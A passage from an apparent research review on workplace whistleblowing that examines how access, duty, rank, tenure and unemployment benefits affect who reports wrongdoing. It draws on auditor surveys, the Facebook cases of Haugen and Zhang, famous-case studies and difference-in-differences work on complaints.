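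The evidence for access is the most direct. *Whistle-blowing to internal auditors* (Read and Rama, 2003) surveyed 129 chief internal auditors of US manufacturing companies. In the previous two years, 71% had received whistleblowing complaints, and 65% of the complaints turned out to be true. Auditors were more likely to receive complaints if they helped monitor compliance with the company's code of conduct and if the board's audit committee supported them, so their access depends partly on how the company sets up the job.

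The number of reports attributed to internal auditors also depends on other employees' willingness to speak. If a warehouse worker tells the auditor about a theft and the auditor tells the board, a study of reports to the board will count the auditor as the source.

The table shows what each explanation predicts in three situations, assuming that it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Auditors and other staff get the same evidence | Researchers assign a duty to report at random | An auditor moves to a different job |
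|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Both groups report equally often | No effect | She sees less, but is as ready to report what she sees |
| Duty | Auditors report more | People with the duty report more | She becomes less ready to report what she sees |
| Selection | Auditors report more | No effect | She remains readier to report than her new colleagues |

Studies with hypothetical scenarios come close to the first situation, because everyone reads the same facts. In her 2006 dissertation, Seifert gave scenarios to 273 internal auditors and 244 management accountants, and varied how fair the whistleblowing circumstances were. According to Vadera and colleagues, the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a report would be.

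If auditors do report more than accountants in practice, this result suggests that access is the main reason. But management accountants also deal with financial controls and may feel a similar duty, so a comparison with salespeople might have turned out differently. What people say they would do in a scenario is also a poor guide to what they actually do.

By contrast, Rothwell and Baldwin (2007) surveyed 198 police officers and 184 civilian employees in the US state of Georgia and found the police more inclined to blow the whistle. Their duty to deal with lawbreaking could explain the difference, and so could selection, since some officers presumably chose the job because they care about lawbreaking.

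### Reporting a colleague

To study the second situation in the table, researchers have to vary the duty to report themselves. Trevino and Victor (1992), in *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior*, did this in two scenario studies, one about academic cheating and the other about theft by fast-food restaurant employees. They varied whether group members had a responsibility to report one another and whether the misconduct threatened the group's interests. Participants then judged someone who reported a peer and said how inclined they would be to do the same.

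The evidence that role responsibility had an effect was mixed, and the results differed between the two settings. A field survey gave some evidence that the findings apply to a real workplace. In both scenario studies, participants who thought the person reporting a peer was highly ethical also found that person unlikable. People may therefore dislike someone who reports a colleague even if they think she was right.

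Victor, Treviño and Shapiro followed this up in 1993 with a survey of fast-food employees, with 159 responses from 18 restaurants. Employees who saw reporting as their responsibility were more inclined to report a co-worker for theft. Vadera and colleagues write that this sense of responsibility also predicted actual reporting, but their own table links actual reporting only with inclination to report and with employees' views on the fairness of punishment. Responsibility could still have affected behavior indirectly, by making employees more inclined to report, but that is weaker evidence than a direct link.

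The third situation would best separate the effect of duty from that of selection. If a company moved employees into internal audit for a year whether or not they wanted to go, researchers could measure how the same people responded to wrongdoing before, during and after. Employees who became more willing to report when they joined and less willing when they left would be responding to the job. Without such a study, the safest conclusion is that auditors see more wrongdoing than most employees, and that those who regard reporting as their job are more likely to do it. It remains unclear how much of this willingness they had before they became auditors.

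### Integrity staff at Facebook

Integrity and security teams at social media companies do work that resembles auditing. They look for misinformation, fake accounts and foreign spying on their company's platform. Two former Facebook employees who did this kind of work, Frances Haugen and Sophie Zhang, testified to a UK parliamentary committee in October 2021.

Frances Haugen was a product manager who had worked mainly on ranking and recommendation algorithms at several technology companies. In her statement to a US Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Frances Haugen*, 2021), she said she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her had been radicalized online. She was the lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. During this time, she said she saw Facebook repeatedly resolve conflicts between its profits and people's safety in favor of profits.

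Her account fits all three explanations. She cared about the problem before she took the job, the job was to deal with it, and the work showed her how the company handled it. But her duties don't explain all of her access, since she disclosed internal research on children's safety as well as on misinformation. Good Morning America (2021) quoted Facebook's reply that she had testified "more than six times to not working on the subject matter in question".

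Facebook made this point to discredit her. If it is correct, it also suggests that she could read research from outside her own area, and employees in other jobs may have been able to read it too. In that case, her judgment of the research set her apart more than her access to it. She told the UK committee that she came forward partly because of her expertise in algorithms, which helped her understand how AI can have unintended effects.

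In the UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Haugen said she repeatedly warned people inside Facebook that critical teams had too few staff. She was told that Facebook accomplished "unimaginable things with far fewer resources" than anyone would think possible. While working on counter-espionage, she saw things that worried her about national security but had no idea how to escalate them. Facebook had dissolved the civic integrity team, and she no longer trusted her chain of command. She said that a bus driver would have had a phone number in the break room for reporting a danger to the public.

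An internal auditor with a strong audit committee can take a problem to the board even if her managers would prefer her not to. Haugen's job made her responsible for finding problems, but by her account she had no comparable way to bypass the managers who had to pay for fixing them.

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook until September 2020. She investigated fake engagement (likes, comments and other activity from inauthentic accounts), and between 2018 and 2020 she uncovered networks in 25 countries that manipulated political debate or harassed the opposition. She took her findings to the *Guardian* before testifying to the UK Parliament (Hendrix 2021, *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament*).

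At the hearing, committee member Dean Russell noted that Facebook had taken ten months to deal with an election-related problem, and asked whether it would have acted overnight if its leaders had been liable for the harm. Zhang replied "Potentially", and said it would depend on the form of the liability and how the authorities enforced the rules. The complaint in this case is that Facebook responded slowly, which differs from Haugen's complaint that a warning changed nothing.

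Both women raised problems inside Facebook before going public. Their cases show how integrity work can lead to public dissent, but not how often it does, because they don't include the integrity employees who saw similar problems and stayed silent.

### Ordinary work or whistleblowing

When Haugen told her managers that a team needed more people, she was arguably just doing her job. Brown, Mazurski and Olsen (2008), in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector*, side with Jubb rather than with Near and Miceli in excluding reports that are part of a person's normal role.

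They estimated how much this choice matters using a 2006 survey of 7,663 employees at 118 public agencies, the source of the 39% reporting rate mentioned at the start. They treated a report as probably part of the job if the employee learned of the wrongdoing only because someone reported it to her in her official capacity, or if she was a manager and the only wrongdoers were people below her level. These cases covered 619 people, or 29% of those who had reported something. The researchers then also removed reports that concerned only personnel and workplace grievances, such as bullying or unfair dismissal.

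| What counts as whistleblowing | Employees | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Any formal report of wrongdoing | 2,146 | 28.0% |
| Only reports outside the person's normal role | 1,497 | 19.5% |
| Only those that also went beyond workplace grievances | 913 | 11.9% |

The strictest definition cuts the number of whistleblowers by more than half, but the first step doesn't remove every specialist. An auditor who finds a false invoice in the files hasn't received a report from anyone, so she would still count as a whistleblower if she doesn't manage the person responsible. So would an investigator like Zhang, who searched for fake accounts and found them.

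A stricter test that excluded anyone who felt a duty to report would remove too many people. About 58% of those who reported wrongdoing said they believed they had a legal responsibility to do so and that this was very or extremely important in their decision. In most Australian police services, for instance, every employee may have a legal or contractual duty to report certain kinds of wrongdoing.

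The reporting rate also depends on whom researchers count. Among the 5,473 observers, 39% reported something, but only 27% did so outside their normal role. The 27% figure counts the 619 role reporters as if they had stayed silent. Removing them from the denominator gives 31%. A fair comparison would also exclude people who had a duty to report and didn't, which would raise the rate further, but the survey's two tests don't identify them.

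Another way to draw the line is to ask whether someone with power over the employee wanted her to stop. Ravishankar's *Encouraging Internal Whistleblowing* describes how Cynthia Cooper continued an internal audit at the telecom company WorldCom and alerted the board's audit committee, although the chief financial officer had asked her to postpone the audit. *Time* magazine named her one of its People of the Year for 2002. Her audit was ordinary work until the chief financial officer intervened. She then had to choose between her duty and a senior executive's wishes, a choice much closer to the one other whistleblowers face.

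The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, makes a similar distinction when it rewards whistleblowers. Audit and compliance staff can sometimes qualify for an award if they go to the SEC after their company ignores their internal report, according to *Whistleblowing Intentions for Internal Auditors* (2021).

The problem is smaller for public dissent, because giving internal documents to a newspaper is not part of an integrity specialist's job. Haugen and Zhang would count as whistleblowers under either definition. But whether researchers count internal reports still affects how specialists compare with other employees. Integrity specialists, and safety researchers at AI labs, will look exceptionally outspoken if every routine warning counts. If researchers exclude those warnings, someone who gave ten before going public will seem to have gone straight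 to the press.

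## Rank and tenure: who speaks inside and who goes outside

Findings about seniority also depend on whether researchers count internal reports, because the employees who complain most readily to a manager may not be the ones who go to a regulator or a newspaper. Many studies record rank and tenure (length of service with the employer), but their results often conflict. A 2009 review by Vadera and colleagues found that rank predicted reporting more consistently than tenure did.

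### Rank, performance and age

The review lists position, pay, education and job performance as fairly consistent predictors of whistleblowing. Whistleblowers tend to hold higher-level or supervisory jobs, have more education and perform better than inactive observers. Much of the evidence comes from early Merit Systems Protection Board surveys. In the 1980 survey, Miceli and Near found that federal whistleblowers had higher pay and positions than inactive observers. Their 1988 paper linked reporting with holding a professional job and with recent recognition for good performance.

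"Fairly consistent" overstates the agreement, since Vadera and colleagues' review also names five studies that found no association with performance, education or position. Some of these are weak counterexamples. Keenan's 2000 survey covered only managers, 725 of them, so it could compare senior managers with junior ones but not managers with everyone else. Goldman's 2001 study asked 439 workers who had lost their jobs whether they had decided to claim discrimination, which is a complaint about one's own treatment. The review is also inconsistent about Goldman's study, because its table lists education among the factors that affected the workers' decision.

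More recent studies also offer little evidence that rank matters. Oelrich found no detectable effect of rank among private-sector employees, and supervisory status and tenure added little to the model that Dungan and colleagues built from the 2010 federal survey.

The link between whistleblowing and good performance is hard to reconcile with research on employee voice. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, 2017) found that promotive voice, which proposes improvements, goes with better job performance, while prohibitive voice, which warns about harmful practices, goes with worse. Whistleblowing is much closer to a warning than to a suggestion, so one might expect whistleblowers to perform worse than their colleagues. Perhaps good performers feel secure enough to report a problem, and their supervisors then rate them lower for doing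 so. A study that measures performance and speaking up at the same time can't separate those two effects.

Studies disagree on whether older employees are more likely to report wrongdoing. The usual argument is that they have more power and therefore less to fear. Goldman found that older workers were more likely to claim discrimination, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2009 that older employees in China were less likely to report internally, and at least five other studies found no relationship. *Employee Attitudes and Intentions Towards Whistleblowing in Estonia* (Puh and Tõkke, 2024) analyzed a survey of 8,031 employees, which did not cover actual reporting, and found that age and managerial position both mattered for attitudes or intentions. Older Estonians were more reserved about whistleblowing, which Puh and Tõkke tentatively attribute to the country's history. Age may therefore bring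 security in one country and memories of informers in another.

Results on gender are just as mixed. Men reported more in Miceli and Near's 1988 analysis, women said they would report more in Seifert's study of auditors and accountants, and at least four other studies found no difference.

### Newcomers and long-serving staff

Findings on tenure also look inconsistent until researchers separate internal from external reports. Vadera and colleagues conclude that, overall, employees with longer tenure are more likely to report internally and those with shorter tenure externally. A study that combined internal and external reports could miss both tendencies, because they would partly cancel out.

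The review gives three reasons why newcomers might go outside the organization. They know less about the proper internal channels. They have less standing, or fewer "idiosyncrasy credits", the psychologist Edwin Hollander's term for the tolerance that group members earn by showing competence and following the group's norms. They have also invested less in the organization, so they may care less about fixing the problem from within.

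Suppose two engineers at a chemical company discover the same falsified safety test, one in her third month and the other in her fifteenth year. The veteran knows which director to call, and the director knows her work. She also has friends and a pension to protect, and would probably prefer that the company fix the problem quietly. The newcomer may know only her own supervisor, who might have signed the test.

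If newcomers go outside because they don't know the internal channels, training should lead more of them to report internally. The 2010 federal survey gives this some support, because whistleblowers whose agencies had taught them about whistleblowing were slightly more likely to keep their reports internal. But if newcomers go outside because they lack standing, training may not help, since they could know every channel and still expect nobody to listen.

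Newcomers may also report less often. Stansbury and Victor found in 2009 that young and short-tenured employees perceived less informal pressure from colleagues to do the right thing, and that such pressure encouraged whistleblowing. A company's newest staff could therefore make few reports but take a large share of them outside.

### What court cases show about tenure

The main evidence that external whistleblowers have shorter tenure is a 1998 study by Dworkin and Baucus, which started with 63 US legal cases about wrongful firing in violation of public policy. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, but most states make an exception when the dismissal conflicts with an important public interest. For example, an employee fired for reporting a crime may be able to sue.

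Only 33 of the 63 cases involved whistleblowing. Dworkin and Baucus compared the internal and external whistleblowers in those cases and found that the external ones had shorter tenures, better evidence of wrongdoing, and more success in changing the organization's practices, but suffered more extensive retaliation. Everyone in both groups had been fired, so the difference in retaliation must come from what else their employers did to them.

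Court records leave out most whistleblowers. A long-serving employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem had no reason to sue, and neither did someone whose employer ignored the report but let her keep her job. Others will have resigned, settled privately or been unable to afford a lawyer. The study can therefore show how internal and external whistleblowers differ among people who lost their jobs and sued, but the difference may not hold for whistleblowers in general.

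The law itself could create a difference in tenure. Callahan and Dworkin (1994), in *Who blows the whistle to the media, and why*, note that under the public policy exception, internal whistleblowers were substantially less likely to win than people who had gone to a government agency. An employee with a weak claim might sue only if she had lost a great deal, and long-serving employees may have more pay and benefits to recover. The invented figures below show how a difference in tenure could arise even if tenure had no effect on where people reported.

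| Invented example | Fired newcomers | Fired long-serving staff | Newcomers who sue | Long-serving staff who sue | Newcomers' share of court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported internally | 20 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Reported externally | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Newcomers make up half of each group of fired employees. In court, they account for 50% of the external cases but only 17% of the internal ones, so a researcher who read the court records would conclude that newcomers prefer to go outside.

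The bias could also run the other way. If companies readily fire newcomers who complain internally but tolerate the same complaint from long-serving staff, the court records will overrepresent newcomers among internal complainants. The true difference in tenure would then be larger than the one Dworkin and Baucus found. Their 33 cases can't show which of these happened.

Miceli and Near's 1988 analysis supports the other half of the pattern, that long-serving employees report internally. It found that federal employees who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had served longer. Vadera and colleagues treat this as a finding about internal whistleblowing because over 78% of employees who reported something told their immediate supervisor. That reading is reasonable, but the analysis compared people who reported with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that long-serving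 employees prefer internal channels to external ones.

Several other studies found no significant relationship. *Predictors of external whistleblowing* (Sims and Keenan, 1998) found that tenure, age, education, job satisfaction and commitment to the organization did not predict external whistleblowing, while support from supervisors, informal policies, gender and personal ideals did. The table lists the studies for which Vadera and colleagues describe the participants.

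| Study | Participants | Result for tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin and Baucus (1998) | 33 fired whistleblowers in court cases | External whistleblowers had shorter tenure |
| Miceli and Near (1988) | Federal employees who saw wrongdoing | Those who reported had longer tenure |
| Sims and Keenan (1998) | 248 adult business students | No significant relationship |
| Keenan (2000) | 725 managers | No significant relationship |
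| Rothwell and Baldwin (2007) | 382 police and civilian employees in Georgia | No significant relationship |
| Zhang and colleagues (2009) | Would-be whistleblowers in China | No significant relationship |

The two studies that found a relationship both looked at real reports, while most of the others asked people what they would do. This weakens the null results. Someone who imagines finding fraud at a fictional company has no reputation or old friends in management there, whether she has spent one year or twenty in her actual job. If tenure matters because of the standing it brings, a hypothetical scenario leaves that standing out. The pattern Vadera and colleagues describe is plausible, but only one small and unusual sample directly supports the claim about going outside.

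### Why managers may have less need of the public

Research on employee voice offers better evidence about rank, but only for what happens inside an organization. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022) reviews 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021. It defines voice as informal, discretionary communication directed upward and explicitly excludes external whistleblowing, so an employee who says nothing at work and then calls a reporter shows no voice under this definition.

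Communication researchers also classify dissent by whom employees complain to. Upward dissent goes to supervisors and managers, latent dissent goes to co-workers who can't change anything, and displaced dissent goes to family and friends outside work. Displaced dissent leaves the organization but is private, so it differs from public dissent.

Earlier studies found that managers express more dissent to their superiors than other employees do. *The relationship between management vs nonmanagement status and women employees' dissent expression* (Oommen, 2024) found the same among 1,011 employed women in the US. The women managers were more likely to use ways of dissenting that signal influence in the organization, but they also made more use of those that signal a lack of it. A management title may therefore give a woman more opportunities to object without making her fully confident that anyone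 will listen. Some forms of dissent also differed between white women and women of color.

Kassing and McDowell surveyed 141 full-time employees about how fair they thought their organization was and how they expressed dissent. Managers who considered it fairer took more of their objections to their superiors and fewer to family and friends. Non-managers who considered it fairer complained less to co-workers and to people at home, but the study does not report that they took more objections to their superiors. Perhaps fairness encourages managers to raise problems because they already have someone to raise them with, while it only gives other employees less to complain about. The sample is small, though, and managers might call their organization fair because it had listened to their objections.

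These results suggest why people with access to leaders may have less need to go public. A research director who meets the chief executive every week can object in person, delay a project or threaten to resign, and the company would have to take that threat seriously. A technician with the same objection can tell her supervisor, who may be unable or unwilling to act. Even if both care equally about the problem, the director has several things to try before going to a newspaper. If one of these works, people outside the company may never learn that she objected.

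Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, similarly suggest that older, longer-serving and more senior employees are more likely to have the "commitment and power to employ voice", whereas others might leave.

Access to leaders helps only if they are willing to listen, and it helps little if they are responsible for the wrongdoing. The director may then be worse off than the technician, because she has already spoken to the most powerful person in the company and has no one higher to tell. Access could therefore make public dissent rarer among senior staff without preventing it in the most serious disputes.

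### Who goes to the press

Callahan and Dworkin tested some of these ideas on people who had told the news media. They expected media whistleblowers to be mostly low-level or non-professional employees, who lack influence inside and can gain some by going to a reporter. Both of their datasets covered mainly public employees. The Merit Systems Protection Board's 1980 survey included 25 whistleblowers who had gone to the media and 1,047 who had not. A study by James Perry covered federal whistleblowers who had used formal channels and others who had bypassed them.

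The results from the two datasets conflict. The last column of the table gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the groups were alike. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Source | Media whistleblowers compared with others | Rank this suggests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 survey | Less likely to write performance appraisals | Lower | 0.067 |
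| 1980 survey | Less likely to have reported as a routine part of the job | Lower | 0.082 |
| Perry | Less likely to do routine tasks | Higher | 0.011 |
| Perry | More likely to hold a position critical to the flow of work | Higher | 0.034 |

Neither dataset showed a difference in pay grade. In the 1980 survey, 36% of media whistleblowers had jobs that involved audits, investigations or inspections, compared with 46% of the others. The media group had only 25 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

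Callahan and Dworkin suggest that the higher-ranking employees in Perry's data preferred journalists because they knew enough about government watchdogs to expect little from them. But the way Perry found his media whistleblowers may matter more. He identified them from news stories and a whistleblower activist's records, so their accounts had already attracted attention. The 1980 survey went to randomly selected federal employees, so it could have included a clerk who called a reporter and never heard back. If journalists prefer sources in important jobs, whistleblowers who appear in the news will tend to rank higher than those who contact reporters without getting coverage. The two datasets would then differ even if rank had no effect on willingness to call a reporter.

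The data are more informative about the circumstances in which people turned to the press. In Perry's study, media whistleblowers were more likely to accuse members of the group that ran the organization, and much more likely to report problems that involved over $100,000 or happened frequently. In the 1980 survey, about 96% of media whistleblowers lacked confidence that officials above their supervisor would refrain from retaliating, compared with nearly 80% of the others. Their confidence in their immediate supervisors was about the same as everyone else's.

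Among whistleblowers who had reported to someone in their immediate work group, nearly 95% of those who went to the media said the problem had not been fully resolved or that they did not expect it to be, compared with 81% of those who didn't go to the media (p = 0.096). The survey didn't record the order in which people made their reports, so it can't show whether failed internal reports led them to go to the press. Callahan and Dworkin also made dozens of comparisons, and a few would probably have had p-values below 0.05 by chance. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that access to leaders stops helping when the leaders are responsible for the problem.

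A powerful wrongdoer may also discourage people from reporting at all. Lee, Heilmann and Near studied 1,952 women in the federal government who had experienced sexual harassment, and found that a harasser's higher rank directly made reporting less likely. Higher rank also indirectly made reporting more likely, because harassment by higher-ranking men and women tended to take more forms, and women who experienced more forms were more likely to report. So misconduct by senior people could reduce the number of whistleblowers overall while making those who do report more likely to go outside the organization.

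### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Most well-known whistleblowers are not junior employees. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines past cases to help policymakers design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours filling in 58 fields from interviews, news articles and academic sources.

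At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they accused. About 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and executives alone made up at least a third of the whole sample. The average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. Most worked for organizations with more than 10,000 employees. Beri and Baker suggest that executives are common because they have the most access to information. We can't use their results to check the pattern for tenure, because they report age but not length of service.

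Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organization and half to someone outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Beri and Baker note that a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, which was not limited to famous cases, also found that whistleblowers turn to more independent recipients with each attempt. This makes it credible that whistleblowers tend to move from inside recipients to outside ones.

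The 83% figure is weak evidence about whistleblowers in general, because the lists overrepresent people who reported externally. A few internal reports become famous, as Cynthia Cooper's did at WorldCom, but most are known only to the people involved and could never appear on a public list. In the 2010 federal survey, four-fifths of whistleblowers never reported outside their agency.

The famous cases may also over-represent people who went straight to a journalist or a regulator, because that may make a better news story than reporting internally for a long time. Half of the famous whistleblowers went outside first, whereas about three-quarters of the federal employees who reported externally had also reported internally. The comparison is rough, because many of the federal employees had only told a union representative, and some of the famous whistleblowers may have reported internally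 later.

Beri and Baker acknowledge these problems. Their sample is small, favors famous cases, and contains only whistleblowers whose reports had some effect on the wrongdoing. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the fact that anonymous people rarely become famous. Because the sample lacks silent observers, they also recorded what they could about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and didn't report it, but this information was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

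Without those colleagues, the high proportion of senior people can't show that senior employees are readier to speak. The ratio of senior to junior people among famous whistleblowers depends on four other ratios:

$$\frac{\text{senior speakers}}{\text{junior speakers}} = \frac{\text{senior staff}}{\text{junior staff}} \times R_{\text{sees}} \times R_{\text{speaks}} \times R_{\text{famous}}$$

Each $R$ is a probability for senior employees divided by the same probability for junior employees. $R_{\text{sees}}$ compares their chances of seeing wrongdoing, $R_{\text{speaks}}$ their chances of reporting it if they see it, and $R_{\text{famous}}$ their chances of becoming well known if they report it. If 80% of the insiders were mid-level or above, the left side is 80/20, or 4.

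Suppose that 30% of the staff at these organizations were mid-level or above. The first ratio on the right is then 30/70, or about 0.43, and the three $R$s must multiply to about 9.3. If senior employees were twice as likely as junior employees to see wrongdoing and twice as likely to become famous, they must have been about 2.3 times as ready to report it. If they were four times as likely to see it and five times as likely to become famous, they must have been less than half as ready to report it.

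Both sets of assumptions produce the same list of famous whistleblowers. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how many senior and junior employees saw the wrongdoing, and how many in each group reported it without becoming famous.

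## Unemployment benefits: what happens when losing the job costs less

Senior employees usually have more to fall back on than junior ones, such as savings, a reputation in their field and contacts at other companies. This could make it easier for them to report wrongdoing, because losing the job would harm them less. But comparing employees who have more to fall back on with those who have less is a poor test of this idea, because the qualities that attract job offers may also lead people to speak.

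Suppose 100 highly able employees and 100 less able ones have seen the same fraud. A rival company has made offers to 60 of the able employees and 20 of the others. The offers don't affect anyone's decision to report it. With or without an offer, 30% of the able employees report the fraud, perhaps because they understand the evidence better, and 10% of the others do. So 20 of the 80 people with offers report it (25%), as do 20 of the 120 without (17%). A researcher who couldn't measure ability would conclude that an offer makes people one and a half times as likely to report fraud.

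Someone who has decided to report may also save money or look for another job first, so the decision can cause the financial security rather than result from it. Surveys about employees' fears don't solve this problem, because they are usually done after the decision. A better test needs the cost of losing a job to change before the employee decides whether to report, and the employee must not have caused the change.

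Unemployment insurance provides one. US states pay a weekly benefit, for a limited time, to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. When a state changes the benefit, losing a job becomes cheaper or more expensive for able and less able workers alike. Researchers can then compare the change in reporting in that state with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences:

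$$\text{effect} = (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})_{\text{changed states}} - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})_{\text{other states}}$$

Here $R$ measures reporting. The first subtraction removes lasting differences between states, and the second removes national trends. The method assumes that reporting would have followed the same trend in both groups if no state had changed its benefits.

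### Higher benefits and safety complaints

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied whether employees file more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits. They counted complaints about individual facilities, such as a plant or warehouse, and found that complaints rose when benefits did. Violations and penalties rose too.

The increase in violations matters because generous benefits could also encourage baseless complaints, since an employee who only wants to annoy her boss also has less to lose. Baseless complaints would not have given the regulator new violations to penalize, so the increase suggests that at least some of the additional complaints concerned real hazards.

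A rise in violations doesn't show that the new complaints were as well founded as the old ones. Suppose that 100 complaints used to lead to 50 violations, and that 120 complaints now lead to 56. Only 6 of the 20 extra complaints produced a violation. An inspector who visits because of a weak complaint may also notice an unrelated problem.

The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, which Heese and Pérez-Cavazos used as signs that retaliation was more likely. This fits the idea that benefits work by making dismissal less frightening, because employees who don't expect to lose their jobs have little use for insurance against it. But part of the pattern could also arise because firms with weak controls have more hazards for employees to complain about.

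Complaints can also fall without a workplace becoming safer. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) studied counties that joined Secure Communities, an immigration enforcement program. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, complaints to safety regulators fell substantially while injuries increased. Grittner and Johnson think the most likely explanation is that employers put less effort into safety once workers were less willing to complain.

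Protection from dismissal seems to have the opposite effect. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted the public policy exception, which allows some fired whistleblowers to sue. They attribute 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of the exception. It also protects workers who claim compensation for an injury, so whistleblowing may account for only part of the improvement.

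### How stronger cases can reveal silence

If employers behave worse when workers are afraid, the number of complaints can stay the same while more people keep quiet. Dahl and Knepper tried to avoid this problem in *Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (*American Economic Review*, March 2026) by looking at the strength of complaints instead of their number.

Dahl and Knepper studied charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. In an earlier draft (2022), they note that at least 1 in 28 US workers say in anonymous surveys that they were sexually harassed at work in the past year, while only 1 in 11,000 files a charge. That is about one charge for every 390 people harassed. The EEOC notifies the employer within ten days, so a worker can't expect to stay anonymous. More than 60% of the charges allege retaliation,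 and about 70% of those involve a firing.

In Dahl and Knepper's model, a worker weighs what she could gain from filing against what she would lose if her employer fired her for it. The expected loss is

$$L = \theta\,[\,w - q\,w' - (1-q)\,b\,]$$

where $\theta$ is the chance of a retaliatory firing, $w$ is her current pay, $q$ is the chance that she finds another job, $w'$ is what that job would pay, and $b$ is the unemployment benefit. When jobs are scarce, $q$ falls. When a state cuts benefits, $b$ falls. The expected loss rises in both cases.

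A worker who files a harassment charge can gain compensation and an end to the harassment. Compensation is usually small, averaging about $6,000. But a worker with a more serious case is more likely to win and has more to gain from stopping the harassment. Each worker therefore files only if her case is serious enough, and the more she expects to lose by filing, the more serious it has to be. As the expected loss rises, the least serious cases disappear first, so the remaining charges are stronger on average.

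Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers have 40 strong cases and 60 weaker ones, and that the EEOC would uphold 40% of the strong cases and 10% of the weaker ones. If they file all 100, it upholds 22, or 22%. If higher unemployment leads 30 people with weaker cases to stay silent, it upholds 19 of 70, or 27%. The success rate rises, but three people whose claims the EEOC would have upheld never filed. The other 27 may have been harassed too, because the law prohibits harassment only if it is frequent or severe enough to create a hostile workplace, or if it leads to something like a firing or demotion.

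Dahl and Knepper measure the strength of charges by the share with merit. A charge has merit if the company settles, if the worker withdraws it after receiving something in return, or if the EEOC investigates and finds reasonable cause. Inferring workers' silence from the strength of charges is valid only if the EEOC applies the same standard in good times and bad, and if the seriousness of harassment doesn't change for reasons unrelated to workers' willingness to report it.

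### Scarce jobs

Dahl and Knepper first compared counties as their unemployment rose and fell between 1995 and 2016, using nearly 195,000 sexual harassment charges. For each additional percentage point of unemployment, the share of charges with merit rose by about 0.3% of its usual level. The increase was about 0.5% when they compared industries within states, and their 2021 version reported 0.5–0.7% for that type of comparison.

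These effects are tiny. The usual share with merit is 25.5%, so a 0.3% increase adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even an increase in unemployment from 4.5% to 10%, as in the Great Recession, would raise the share only to about 25.9%. The estimates are larger, from 0.7% to 3.0% per point, when Dahl and Knepper use the unemployment rate instead of the number of unemployed people, though the smallest is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

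Settlements don't seem to explain the increase. Findings of reasonable cause rose by 0.6% per point of unemployment, while settlements didn't clearly change. Settlements could have mattered because a worker short of money might settle sooner in a recession, which would raise the share of claims with merit even if nobody had become more reluctant to file.

The number of charges provides more direct evidence of silence. For each percentage point increase in unemployment, charges that involved neither a firing nor retaliation fell by nearly 5%. The remaining charges fell by about 1%, which could be due to chance. Many people who filed the first kind of charge presumably still had a job to protect, whereas most who filed the second kind said their employer had already fired or punished them.

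### North Carolina's benefit cut

In July 2013 North Carolina tightened eligibility for unemployment benefits and cut the maximum from $535 a week for 26 weeks to $350 a week for 20 weeks. The most a person could receive from the regular state program fell from about $14,000 to $7,000, and unemployed people in the state lost access to a further 47 weeks of federal benefits. The state made these cuts because its unemployment fund was nearly insolvent, and the job market was recovering at the time, so a worsening economy probably doesn't explain what followed.

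Before the cut, 21.1% of sexual harassment charges in North Carolina had merit. After it, that share rose by 6.7 percentage points, or 31.8%, relative to other Southern states that had not changed their benefits. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 11 points. The 2021 version put the increase at more than 30%, similar to this final estimate.

According to the 2022 draft, 192 of the 778 charges filed in North Carolina after the cut had merit, or 24.7%, only 3.6 points higher than before. The rest of the estimated effect apparently reflects a decline in the other states, which Dahl and Knepper assume North Carolina would have shared without the cut. The assumption is reasonable because the shares of charges with merit had been falling together before the cut. In a separate check, they found that the effect stays above zero unless the difference in trends could have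 shifted by about five points from one period to the next.

Six other states shortened the duration of benefits without reducing the weekly payment. When Dahl and Knepper analyzed these states together with North Carolina, the share of charges with merit rose by 14% among those involving a firing or retaliation and by 6% among the rest. One would expect this difference if benefits matter because they reduce the financial loss from a retaliatory firing. But the group of other charges was small, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

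The benefit cut also helps address an objection to the results on unemployment. In a recession, companies may have less money to fight charges, so the EEOC might uphold more of them even if workers file exactly as before. A cut in unemployment benefits shouldn't leave companies with less money to fight charges.

### Silence or worse behavior

The number of charges in North Carolina hardly changed relative to other Southern states after the cut, although we would expect fewer charges if the cut silenced people. The best estimate is a 2% fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 13%.

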